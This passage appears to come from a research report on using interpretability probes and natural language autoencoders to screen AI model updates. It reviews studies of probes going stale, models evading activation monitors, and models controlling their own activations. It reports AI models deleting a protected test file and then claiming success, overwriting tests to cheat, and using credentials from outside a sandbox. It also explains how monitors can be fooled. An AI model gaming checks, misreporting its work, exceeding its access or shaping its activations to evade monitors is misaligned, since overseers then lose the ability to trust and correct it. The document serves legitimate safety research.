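Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring uncovered, but it never used feature activations as a direct training signal, which would have optimised the model directly against the features. The fixes still create some indirect pressure, because staff repair the problems that the features reveal and leave the others in place. This pressure is probably much weaker than that from a reward based on the features, but a long series of fixes could still favour misconduct that the features don't register.

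One step in this release did have the form of a gate. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, which it had not done for any earlier model, and let staff use an early version widely only after the review succeeded. The company has shown that it will hold a model back, but the reason it gave for later limiting this one to a small number of partners was its hacking abilities, which ordinary tests revealed. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for several kinds of risk, while Anthropic analysed the internals itself.

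### Why a stronger feature can mean safer behaviour

To see how post-training affected misconduct, the researchers cut off transcripts in which the model had misbehaved just before the bad action. They then had both the base model, which had no post-training, and the final model continue from there. Cheating on tasks and overeager actions increased most during post-training, while concealment and destructive actions decreased modestly.

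The search for an internal cause was much less successful. Anthropic found that an individual feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training and did not clearly correlate with how much the feature's activation had shifted. In some cases, a simple search of the training data for telltale phrases or commands explained a change better. A gate that scores updates by which features grew therefore has a serious problem, because the same feature may do something different in the new version.

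Steering experiments on earlier versions of the model included a session in which the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe and risky code made the search rarer, because the model refused to go on more often. Suppressing the feature also made the search rarer, because the model tended not to consider it at all. In some other cases, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, and only stronger amplification reduced it. A gate that rejected every update in which this feature grew might therefore reject one that made the model more cautious.

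The names of the emotion directions were just as misleading for anyone looking for alarming features. Amplifying peaceful or relaxed states increased destructive actions, apparently because the model deliberated less, while amplifying frustration or paranoia reduced them. Between the base and final models, the emotion directions mostly stayed at similar levels, while those for rigour grew stronger, which fits with post-training having taught the model to think before acting.

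### Putting activations into words

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text, so researchers don't have to interpret features one by one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each autoencoder from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate ĥ of the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description with no information about h would lead to a high error. The trained autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variance in activations, while guessing the average activation every time would account for 0%.

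That objective does not require readable or truthful English, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers first trained both on summaries written by another Claude model, which kept the descriptions readable. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

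Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, covers an audit that used the method. Early versions of the model had sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The method's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before any obvious cue in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. The internal reading helped trace a bad update to its source, which the feature rankings for Mythos Preview did not do.

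Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evaluation awareness that the model did not state. They found signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. The rate in real coding sessions was 4%, which came from two sessions about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made prompts more realistic. These results support the method as a relative measure, although nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test.

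The descriptions also contain many false statements. A verbalizer may correctly report that a text concerns a Korean dynasty and then name a source that the text never mentions. The researchers therefore trust broad themes more than details, especially themes that recur over several tokens. One alarming sentence in a description would not be a good reason for a gate to reject an update.

The compute required also limits the method. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or of a full reinforcement learning run. This makes training directly on the descriptions less likely for now, but it isn't a commitment to keep them out of training. In the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers used the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then checked by other means. The team released its training code and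 versions for open models, so outsiders can test the method, but not its readings of Claude.

### Releases from June to November 2026

An unfavourable internal reading has not by itself stopped a release. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive. Anthropic still deployed Fable 5, with safeguards. That may have been a reasonable judgment, but a gate that treated such a reading as disqualifying would have blocked the release.

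Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic scored internal readings from its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means the readings connect a state, such as evaluation awareness, to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

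A gate could use a score like this, but Anthropic released the model that scored highest of the four. cheema objects that the card gives little or no indication of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The suppression experiments on Sonnet 4.5 had at least estimated that effect.

The omission matters because some of the behavioural results improved sharply. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. But its outputs also expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes real-world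 behaviour harder to predict. Without a suppression experiment on those scenarios, it is hard to know how much of the drop would carry over to ordinary use.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* raises a related concern about the release decision. Anthropic argues about alignment risk by describing what has changed since its last assessment. Mowshowitz finds this useful but fears that each marginal change could be dismissed, so people could keep relying on an old argument after it has stopped being credible. An internal diff has the same weakness if the developer compares each version only with its immediate predecessor. Mowshowitz also asks what result on biology and hacking would have changed Anthropic's mind, and it is fair to ask the same about the internal readings.

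Outside checks have expanded, but mostly in areas other than internal comparisons, and none of the following examples independently repeats such a comparison. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, which measures what AI systems can do, tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release. For Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic cites METR's testing to support its conclusions about automated AI research. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, but does not test the models.

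### Why nobody can count the misses

A release report includes only what at least one tool or person noticed. To estimate a false acceptance rate, a developer would also need to know how many harmful changes went unnoticed, and nobody knows that number for a real model. Occasionally, a second source of evidence reveals a change that the first one missed.

During training, Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. A verbalizer's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the sparse autoencoder showed no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder's dictionary was too small to have learned one. If the company had used only the autoencoder, it would have seen no sign of this awareness.

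Natural language autoencoders also miss things. In a test that gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model expressed suspicion of a test in writing more often than the autoencoders' descriptions revealed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this to sampling only 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. If a trace is present at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 misses it about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). They could detect these misses only because the model had written down its suspicion.

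An autoencoder can also miss a problem because of the layer it reads. The same researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal this. An autoencoder reading just before the middle of the network revealed the model's motive. Another, reading two thirds of the way through, often named individual biases but not the motive. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 also read two thirds of the way through, so it might have missed a similar motive. A verbalizer may be unable to put some information, such as the trigger for a backdoor, into words at any layer.

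Developers could measure some of these misses by including altered models in their pre-release audits without telling the auditors, then publishing how many the auditors caught. The Haiku experiment was a step in this direction. AI agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the planted motive without access to the training data, but one motive in one model is far too little to estimate a false acceptance rate. Even a large set of planted cases would cover only the kinds of harm someone thought to plant.

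## Experiments that train models against readings of their activations

Anthropic did not train Claude Mythos Preview directly on its feature readings, so the model's release reports give little evidence about how training against a reading affects it. Several research groups have deliberately trained models against readings of their activations. Most hoped to improve a model's behaviour by penalising activations that a probe associates with harm, lying or cheating, and then checked whether the probe still worked. Their results should be compared with a baseline, because probes also fail when nobody trains against them.

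### How fast a probe goes stale on its own

In Dingeto's experiments of July 2026, probes' accuracy fell to near chance within 1,500 training steps, although nothing in the training penalised what the probes read. Probes also failed in all six pairings when Dingeto moved them between models trained from different random starting points.

The repair was simple. Dingeto took activations from both versions of the model on the same text and fitted a map between them:

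old activation ≈ A × new activation + c

Here A is a matrix and c is a fixed list of numbers. Fitting them requires no labels, and the map restored full probe performance in all nine cases. For the two-number network, A would just be the rotation that undoes the 90-degree turn. For real drift, undoing a rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, and full recovery also required stretching or skewing the space along roughly 16 to 64 directions.

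A gate could fit such a map with little extra compute, since it already runs both versions on the same prompts. Fitting the map on one set of prompts and testing it on another would be prudent, because a map fitted on the test prompts could correct for the change that the gate is meant to detect. The map also can't help with a concept that the old probe never read. Dingeto trained models with at most 160 million parameters, but cites concurrent work by Duan that reports the same drift and repair in models with 2 and 7 billion.

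Realigning or refitting a probe works only if the information is still in the activations, and ordinary training can remove it. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a small model so that a probe could easily tell which of 64 chosen words had appeared in the recent text, then continued with ordinary training. Dingeto fitted new probes at each checkpoint and measured their AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). AUROC fell from about 0.99 to 0.84 within 250 steps and to 0.80 after 2,000, close to the 0.78 of a model that had never had the special training. Repeating the special training at every tenth step preserved much of the gain.

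A drop in a refitted probe's score is therefore weak evidence of hiding, at least for information that the model had no other reason to keep readable. The result also suggests that a developer could train each successor to keep such information readable, although whether a word appeared recently is much easier to keep readable than whether an answer is deceptive.

### Satisfying a frozen probe without changing behaviour

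In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models to be safer using probes as the only training signal. To reduce harmfulness, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its tendency to refuse removed. To improve honesty, they trained Qwen3-14B. They fitted the harmfulness probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of labelled answers.

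At each of 50 steps, the model wrote answers and the probe scored its activation at layer 19 for every token. Training then reduced this penalty:

penalty = average of max(0, 1 + z)

The penalty is zero once every token's z is −1 or lower, which is well on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. A second term kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to the original model's.

With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero but the harmful behaviour persisted, with an average harmfulness score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1 across 100 harmful test requests. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted together until the harmful ones crossed the probe's fixed boundary. For example, if the probe flags scores above 0, and harmful answers average 1 and harmless ones −1, lowering every probe score by 2 moves the averages to −1 and −3. The probe then flags almost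 nothing, although the two groups are as far apart as before.

When the researchers updated the probe after every step, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees to follow the model, and the model's behaviour did change. Harmfulness fell substantially, and Qwen's honesty score on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs, rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several.

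A probe can penalise a bad answer without specifying a good one, and the safer answers were often poor. At most 1% of responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals, and many responses, especially from Mistral, were broken text. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for a "bomb" chicken fajita dish. The honesty-trained model's answers stayed coherent.

The result that matters most for a gate is what a newly fitted linear probe could still read. These are its best AUROC scores on held-out answers:

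| Training signal | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear probe | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated linear probe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Frozen set of 16 nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Updated set of 16 nonlinear probes | 0.85 | 0.87 |

For honesty, new probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 after training, compared with 0.99 before. New linear probes worked as well on the models that had completely satisfied a frozen one as on the original models, so refitting the probe would have exposed the problem.

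This is good evidence that the concept survives, but weaker evidence that a gate could rely on it. An AUROC of 0.88 means that a harmful answer scores below a harmless one in 12% of random pairs, which is too many errors for a gate that depends on one probe. The labelled answers also came from a dataset, so the test shows that the model still distinguishes harmful text when it reads it. A gate has to detect whether the model registers harm in what it is about to do. For example, in another answer the Llama model turned a harmful request into a harmless dessert recipe, and a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so it had detected the topic of a harmless answer.

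### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is still monitorable depends on how much of the monitor the developer is allowed to change. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish five levels:

| Level | Monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A new linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe at the same layer |
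| 4 | A new probe at a different layer |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output |

A frozen probe works only at level 1, and Libon's new probes worked at level 2. Success at level 5 doesn't show that the trained model's own internals are readable, because the reading takes place in another network.

Fel and colleagues, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, saw three kinds of change that can defeat the original probe. These changes are easiest to follow in an image model, where the researchers knew the right answer for every picture. They trained Meta's DINOv2 to tell waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They then either penalised the model for relying on the background or removed the background from its activations, and tested whether probes could still detect the background.

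In some runs, the penalty applied to one fixed direction, and the model began to encode the background along another. A new linear probe can find the concept after such a move. The researchers explain the move with a mathematical model of a two-layer network. If training removes a useful concept from one direction, the gradient immediately starts to rebuild it along the directions that the next layer already reads. The speed depends on how much the concept would reduce the remaining error, so the gradient doesn't rebuild a concept that doesn't help with the task.

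Under one form of penalty, the concept instead disappeared from the final layer. The activations for land and water merged, and even a new nonlinear probe couldn't tell them apart. This may be harmless, because later computation can't use information that is no longer there. In a transformer, though, the information would have to be missing from every token's activations, and a probe usually reads only some of them. A probe at an earlier layer may also still find the concept.

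The third change was to a nonlinear encoding. Suppose the activation is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when a concept is present, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. Both groups average (0, 0), and no weighted sum of the two numbers separates them. Their product does, because it is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent. Something similar happened in the bird model after the researchers used a method that equalises the two groups' averages at a middle layer. The original probe's AUROC there fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98.

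Linear probes worked again two layers later, because the layers in between had turned the encoding back into a linear one. A model with a linear final readout has to do this before the information can affect its output, which is a good reason for a gate to read several layers.

| Change at the monitored layer | What can recover the concept |
|---|---|
| Movement to a new direction | A new linear probe |
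| Nonlinear encoding | A nonlinear probe, or a linear probe at a later layer |
| Erasure | Nothing at that layer, though another layer may still contain it |

Refitting a linear probe more often can still miss an unwanted feature. In a small artificial network, the researchers repeatedly found and removed the linear trace of such a feature while training continued. The trace returned in linear form when the removals were far apart, but when they were close together, the network kept using the feature in a form that a linear probe could barely read. A nonlinear probe still recovered 99% of the feature's variation. This was a single run of a toy model, but a nonlinear probe is easy to add. The researchers also caution that their three changes may not be the only ones. For instance, a concept could spread across several layers or tokens, in which case no single probe in the table would suffice.

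### Why it matters whether gradients pass through the probe

Training uses a gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. When the loss includes a probe's deception score, training can reduce the loss in two ways. If a dishonest answer scores 2, training can make the model less likely to give that answer, or it can change the model's activations so that the same answer scores −1. In the second case, the model is still as likely to answer dishonestly, but the probe's score no longer indicates deception.

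If gradients pass through the score, they give exact directions for doing both. If the researchers instead treat the score as a fixed number, the gradient only makes high-scoring answers less likely.

Fel and colleagues compared these cases in a number puzzle where Qwen3.5-9B could cheat by opening a forbidden file that contained the target. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of cheating from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalising a probe's score nearly eliminated cheating in every variant, and honest solutions rose to 96–98%. The probes fared very differently, as their accuracy after 150 updates shows (0.5 is chance):

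| How the score entered training | Original probe | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients passed through it | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Used only as a number | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

The original probe had started at 0.98. The models behaved about equally well, so nobody could have told from their behaviour which one had a broken probe.

The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated Libon and colleagues' harmfulness experiment. When the model was trained with gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, even when the researchers kept refitting the probe used in training. A new linear probe still scored 0.84 to 0.86. When the same probe supplied only a reward, the original probe's AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, so moving the original probe's threshold would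 not have repaired it.

Longer training made this worse. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so it ranked harmful answers below safe ones more often than not. Old probes from about layer 6 onward had also lost accuracy, so switching to another frozen probe would not have helped much. New linear probes still scored 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers, and nonlinear ones added only 0.02 to 0.04. In the language models tested, the concept mostly moved to new linear directions, with little sign of the nonlinear encoding seen in the bird model. Many of these results come from a single run, and the researchers leave open whether they hold for the largest models.

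In a Mistral run that used only rewards, the average difference between harmful and safe activations turned by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe still scored 0.84. A probe can keep working after such a rotation if the part of the difference it reads survives. For example, if the difference changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1.2), it has turned by about 50 degrees, but a probe that reads only the first number still measures the same difference. A gate that rejected updates for large rotations would therefore have raised a false alarm on the Mistral run.

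### Rewards alone can still shift a reading

Not backpropagating through the probe reduces the damage but doesn't always prevent it. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could cheat by overwriting the tests. They lowered the reward for answers that a probe flagged, without passing gradients through the probe, but the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

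The researchers ran the same answers through the trained model and the original and compared the probe's scores to detect a shift in activations. The scores, which range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.24 lower in the trained model. The model first learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed, and its activations shifted only after cheating had become common. Comparing only the first and last versions would not have shown this order.

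The shift was also local. It was largest at layer 22, where the probe read, and smaller at layer 18. Layer 9 did not shift, and layers 27 and 35 shifted slightly in the opposite direction. In the gradient experiment, the damage extended from layer 6 onward. This contrast suggests that pressure from rewards spreads less widely, although the two studies used different models and measures. A gate could use this by also reading layers whose results never influence training. There is no reason to expect ordinary drift to concentrate at the monitored layer, so a shift found mainly there would be evidence of pressure from the monitor.

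Fel and colleagues had found the original probe largely intact after reward-only training. The two results are compatible, because their probe had also lost some accuracy, and Wong and colleagues found that the shift tended to grow as the monitor's penalty became a larger part of the total reward. Weak penalties caused less drift but failed to stop the cheating. With the heaviest penalty scaled to the probe's score, 40% of runs collapsed into answers such as a program that just printed "Hello, world!", which the probe seldom flagged. An internal-diff gate would therefore need a test of ability alongside it.

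Wong and colleagues also tried screening, which excludes any answer the probe flags from training. This eliminated the internal shift, but models still learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed. Even when the researchers used perfect labels to screen out every successful cheat, cheating emerged in four of ten runs, because the filter kept failed attempts at cheating and correct answers that also overwrote the tests.

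Blind spots may matter more than overall accuracy. The researchers simulated monitors that made mistakes at random, and those with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random mistakes are hard to exploit because no style of cheating is safer than any other. With a monitor that is wrong only 10% of the time, cheating also scores lower on average than an honest attempt. An answer earned 0.5 points for running and 3 for passing the tests, and lost 3 if it was flagged. Cheating therefore earns an average of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 points, while an honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time, earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

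A real probe repeatedly misses the same kinds of cheating, so a model that finds one of them can keep using it. The same applies to gates. The earlier estimate of about 100 attempts per success, at a false acceptance rate of 1%, assumed that attempts were independent. If that 1% consists of one recognisable kind of update, a model that has found it once can submit the same kind every time. A low rate measured on a fixed set of test updates could then greatly understate how often the model's updates pass.

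### A near-zero reading from a probe that wasn't working

A low score may also mean that the probe has stopped measuring anything. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on programming problems with one test visible and others hidden. The usual way to cheat was to write a program that returned the visible test's expected answer. Before training, their activation probe had passed a check with an AUROC of 0.775.

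The probe's output was about one billionth from the first recorded training step to the last. In all three runs, 95–97% of the final programs passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. The researchers had validated the probe at the end of the program, but the training code read it after an extra exchange containing the model's statement that it had answered truthfully. The probe gave almost no signal for any answer at that position, so its low output did not result from the model learning to hide anything from it.

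The study also tested two monitors of the written reasoning, which measured how early the model settled on its final answer. The median score was zero in all six runs, while the share of cheating programs ranged from 9% to 94%. Only the hidden tests revealed the difference. The same reassuring score can therefore accompany very different behaviour, though six runs are too few to say how often this happens.

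A gate can detect a broken probe with a positive control. Every comparison would include some inputs that should make the probe fire, such as known deceptive answers, read at the same token position as everything else. If the probe doesn't fire on those, its failure to fire on the other inputs is uninformative, and the gate should not return a result. The reasoning monitors' failure is harder to catch this way, and the researchers conclude that a separate behaviour check is necessary.

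### What carries over to a gate that returns only verdicts

An internal-diff gate checks an update after training has finished. It sends no gradients into that training and doesn't score individual answers. Screening is the most similar of the methods above, and it caused no measurable shift in the probe's reading. The screen also had far more opportunities to influence the model, since it checked about 100,000 answers in a run (256 at each of 400 steps), while a gate might check only a few updates in the same time. A gate should therefore do much less damage to its own probes than a probe in the loss would, although this doesn't show what accept-or-reject selection does over many rounds.

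That protection holds only if the model cannot compute gradients itself. A self-modifying model with access to its own weights and a copy of the gate's probe could train against the probe before submitting an update. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can keep behaving harmfully while its activations pass current monitors, though obfuscation reduced performance on one complex task, writing SQL database code.

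Developers can reduce this risk by running the training themselves, so that any probe in the loss is visible in the code. They can also hide the gate's probes, labelled examples and choice of layers from the model. If models can shape their activations without any training, these precautions wouldn't stop them.

The experiments also suggest that the gate should fit new linear and nonlinear probes to the finished candidate at several layers, using labelled examples that were not used in the candidate's training. If every new probe fails at every layer, the gate can no longer check the candidate, so it should not count the low scores as evidence of safety.

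In their harmfulness experiments, Fel and colleagues also ran the new model's answers through a frozen copy of an older, trusted model and read the copy's activations. Training the new model cannot alter the copy, but the copy can detect only what the text reveals. After long training against these readings, the models began to produce moralising passages and repeated refusals, which scored low for harmfulness. A gate using this method would still have to check the quality of the answers.

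None of these steps makes a gate detect kinds of harmful update that it missed from the start. In the screening runs, the model learned to cheat even though its activations stayed readable, because the probe had never detected some kinds of cheating. If a gate returns only verdicts, a harmful update seems more likely to pass this way than through disguised activations, unless the model can train against the gate in private. A probe refitted on the same labelled examples would probably miss the same kinds of cheating, so the developer also needs to test the gate on kinds of harmful update that were not used to build it.

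## Whether a model can deliberately shape its own representations

Keeping a gate's probes secret and controlling the training code would help less if a model could change its activations at will, without training. Researchers have tested whether models can do this by adapting neurofeedback, a technique from neuroscience. In a human neurofeedback experiment, a scanner records brain activity and a computer turns it into a score. People can learn to change the score without knowing how the computer calculates it.

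### Labels computed from a model's own activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, fitted a version of this into one long prompt, without changing any weights. They used short descriptions of moral and immoral behaviour and worked as follows:

1. Run the model on a sentence and average its activations over the tokens at one layer.
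2. Measure how far that average lies along a chosen direction, and label the sentence 1 or 0 accordingly.
3. Show the model many sentences with their labels (256 in the main control experiments).
4. Ask it either to label a new sentence or to produce the kind of activation that goes with a given label.

The reporting task tests whether the model can label its activations, and the control task tests whether it can produce a requested activation. In the easy form of the control task, the model wrote its own sentence. In the hard form, the researchers supplied the sentence, so the model could change only how it processed the words.

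One of the chosen directions came from a probe trained to separate moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which rank directions by how much the activations vary along them. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families reported and controlled the moral direction best. They did worse on the leading principal components and much worse on the later ones. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activation space. The shifts were much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence.

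The researchers suggest that monitors should read directions that are hard for models to control. This advice is difficult to apply to a gate because a deception probe needs a direction with a clear meaning, and the moral direction, which had a clear meaning, was easy to control.

### Whether the words explain the control

A model could do well on these tasks without access to its own activations. If the sentences labelled 1 mostly describe kind acts, the model can write about another kind act, and its activations will follow from the words.

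In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this explanation for the reporting task. They trained a probe on the input embeddings, which represent words before the model processes them in context. This probe predicted the labels derived from principal components at least as well as the model did. They also shuffled the moral labels before fitting a probe, which gave a direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy on that direction fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. The small accessible space may therefore reflect what any reader could infer from the text.

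A stricter test requires privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines this as access to a quantity that the model can recover from its internal state but an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs cannot. In the experiment, the model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score from 0 to 100 after each. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, but the prompt only asked the model to maximise it. Some sessions rewarded a high probe reading, some a low one, and others gave random scores.

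In the sentiment sessions, the probe's reading at the middle layer rose under all three kinds of feedback, including the random scores, so a rise under one kind alone would not have shown control. When Aoki and colleagues compared the two opposite rewards at the final turn, 45 of 120 tests showed a significant difference in the right direction. Half of the 120 tests measured the model's description of the sentence rather than the model's activations. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 19 of its 30 tests, but the larger Qwen3-32B succeeded in only 6 of 30. Every effect on activations was smaller than half a standard deviation.

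An experiment that fixes the sentence can't test whether a model uses access to its own activations to choose better words. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. A "writer" model produced the sentences, and the scores came from the activations of a "subject" model, which was sometimes the writer itself and sometimes a different model. If models have special access to their own activations, a writer should move its own scores further than an equally skilled model can move them.

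The researchers used 42 scores, most of them designed to have no obvious link to the meaning of the text. They scaled each so that 100 points covered nearly the full range found in ordinary sentences. By turn 20, Google's Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B had moved its own by 11. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and none of the five models tested was significantly better at moving its own scores than other models'. The models seem to have learned from the feedback which sentences scored well.

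Baldelli and colleagues then kept the sentence fixed and tested ten models, using sessions with random scores to correct for drift. By turn 30, Qwen3.5-27B's score was 1.8 points higher when it was trying to raise the score than when it was trying to lower it. The gap was 1.1 points in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma 4 31B, and no other model's gap exceeded 0.2 in either direction. This is good evidence that some models have a little real control, but far too little to hide much. When the researchers used safety monitors as the score, no model learned to lower it.

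Drift had a much larger effect. Over a session, the monitors' scores for the same sentence moved by tens of points, whether the feedback was real or random. A gate should therefore run each test prompt in a fresh conversation and give both versions of the model the same context. Otherwise, a difference in context could easily outweigh the effect of the update.

### Control by instruction

Telling a model what to change produces clearer effects than neurofeedback, which leaves the model to work that out. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it, and measured how closely the activations matched a direction for that word.

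Every model represented a word more strongly when told to think about it, and promising a reward for thinking about it worked about as well. Most models still represented the word above baseline when told not to think about it. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded by the final layer, so it had almost no effect on the output. A gate that read only the final layer would miss a representation like this.

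Lindsey cautions that such control may not require introspection, since the model may use much the same mechanism it uses when it is about to write the word. He tested introspection separately by adding a concept's direction to the model's activations and asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength.

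Singh and colleagues question whether even this success shows introspection. They repeated the test on open-weight models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with the subject. Two models that had passed the original test often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. Even when prompt manipulation was offered as a separate answer, the models could not reliably tell the two apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run the test on Lindsey's Claude models, and they don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection.

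For a gate, how much a model can control its activations matters more than whether that control counts as introspection. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) measured this control in 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. It combined six kinds of control into a score from 0 to 1, and the models scored from 0.059 to 0.538. Llama 3.1 8B, an old and fairly weak model, scored highest, and newer models often scored lower than older ones in the same family. A developer therefore can't infer this ability from a model's general capability and would have to measure it for each version.

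Every model could strengthen a concept on request, and most could roughly match a requested intensity from 1 to 4. No model could confine the change to a chosen layer. When told not to think about a concept, most only reduced it to the level it would have had without being mentioned. Even this limited control was enough to get past four kinds of activation monitor in most trials of a simple copying task.

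None of the developers is known to have trained for this ability, but it grew during ordinary training. In two Olmo models, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining to about 0.4 at the end. Gemma 3 27B could strengthen a concept even while factoring polynomials, although the effect weakened as the problems became harder.

Suppressing "bread" while copying a sentence about a bus is an easy case, because the copying doesn't depend on the concept of bread. A deceptive model might have to suppress a concept that its deception relies on. The monitor tests by Baldelli and colleagues come closer to this, because the models had to repeat sentences that the monitors already flagged, and suppression failed in those tests. A gate would also use its own prompts, which would not include an instruction to hide anything. The updated model would have to recognise the prompts as a test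 and suppress the right concepts without being told to. Recent Claude models often recognise tests, but none of these experiments tested recognition and suppression together.

### From one conversation to a lasting update

None of these experiments changed the models' weights. Ji-An and colleagues point out that animals and people have learned to control single neurons, but that the training usually takes hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the connections between neurons. The closest equivalent in a language model is a weight update. A model's weak control over its activations within a conversation is therefore poor evidence that it couldn't choose a weight update that would change them the way it wanted.

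| | Control within a conversation | Choosing an update |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Activations on the current text | Weights, or the prompts and code around the model |
| How long it lasts | Until the conversation ends | Until a later update reverses it |
| Feedback | A score after every turn | One verdict per proposal |
| Main limit | Access to its own activations | Ability to predict or test what training will do |

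Models failed to target a single layer when instructed to, but this limit may not apply to self-modification, because an update can alter every layer. Gradient training against probes has already moved representations much further than neurofeedback has. But a model that chooses training data controls the result only indirectly, and it may get no feedback on its choice until a full training run is finished.

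### How far models already choose updates

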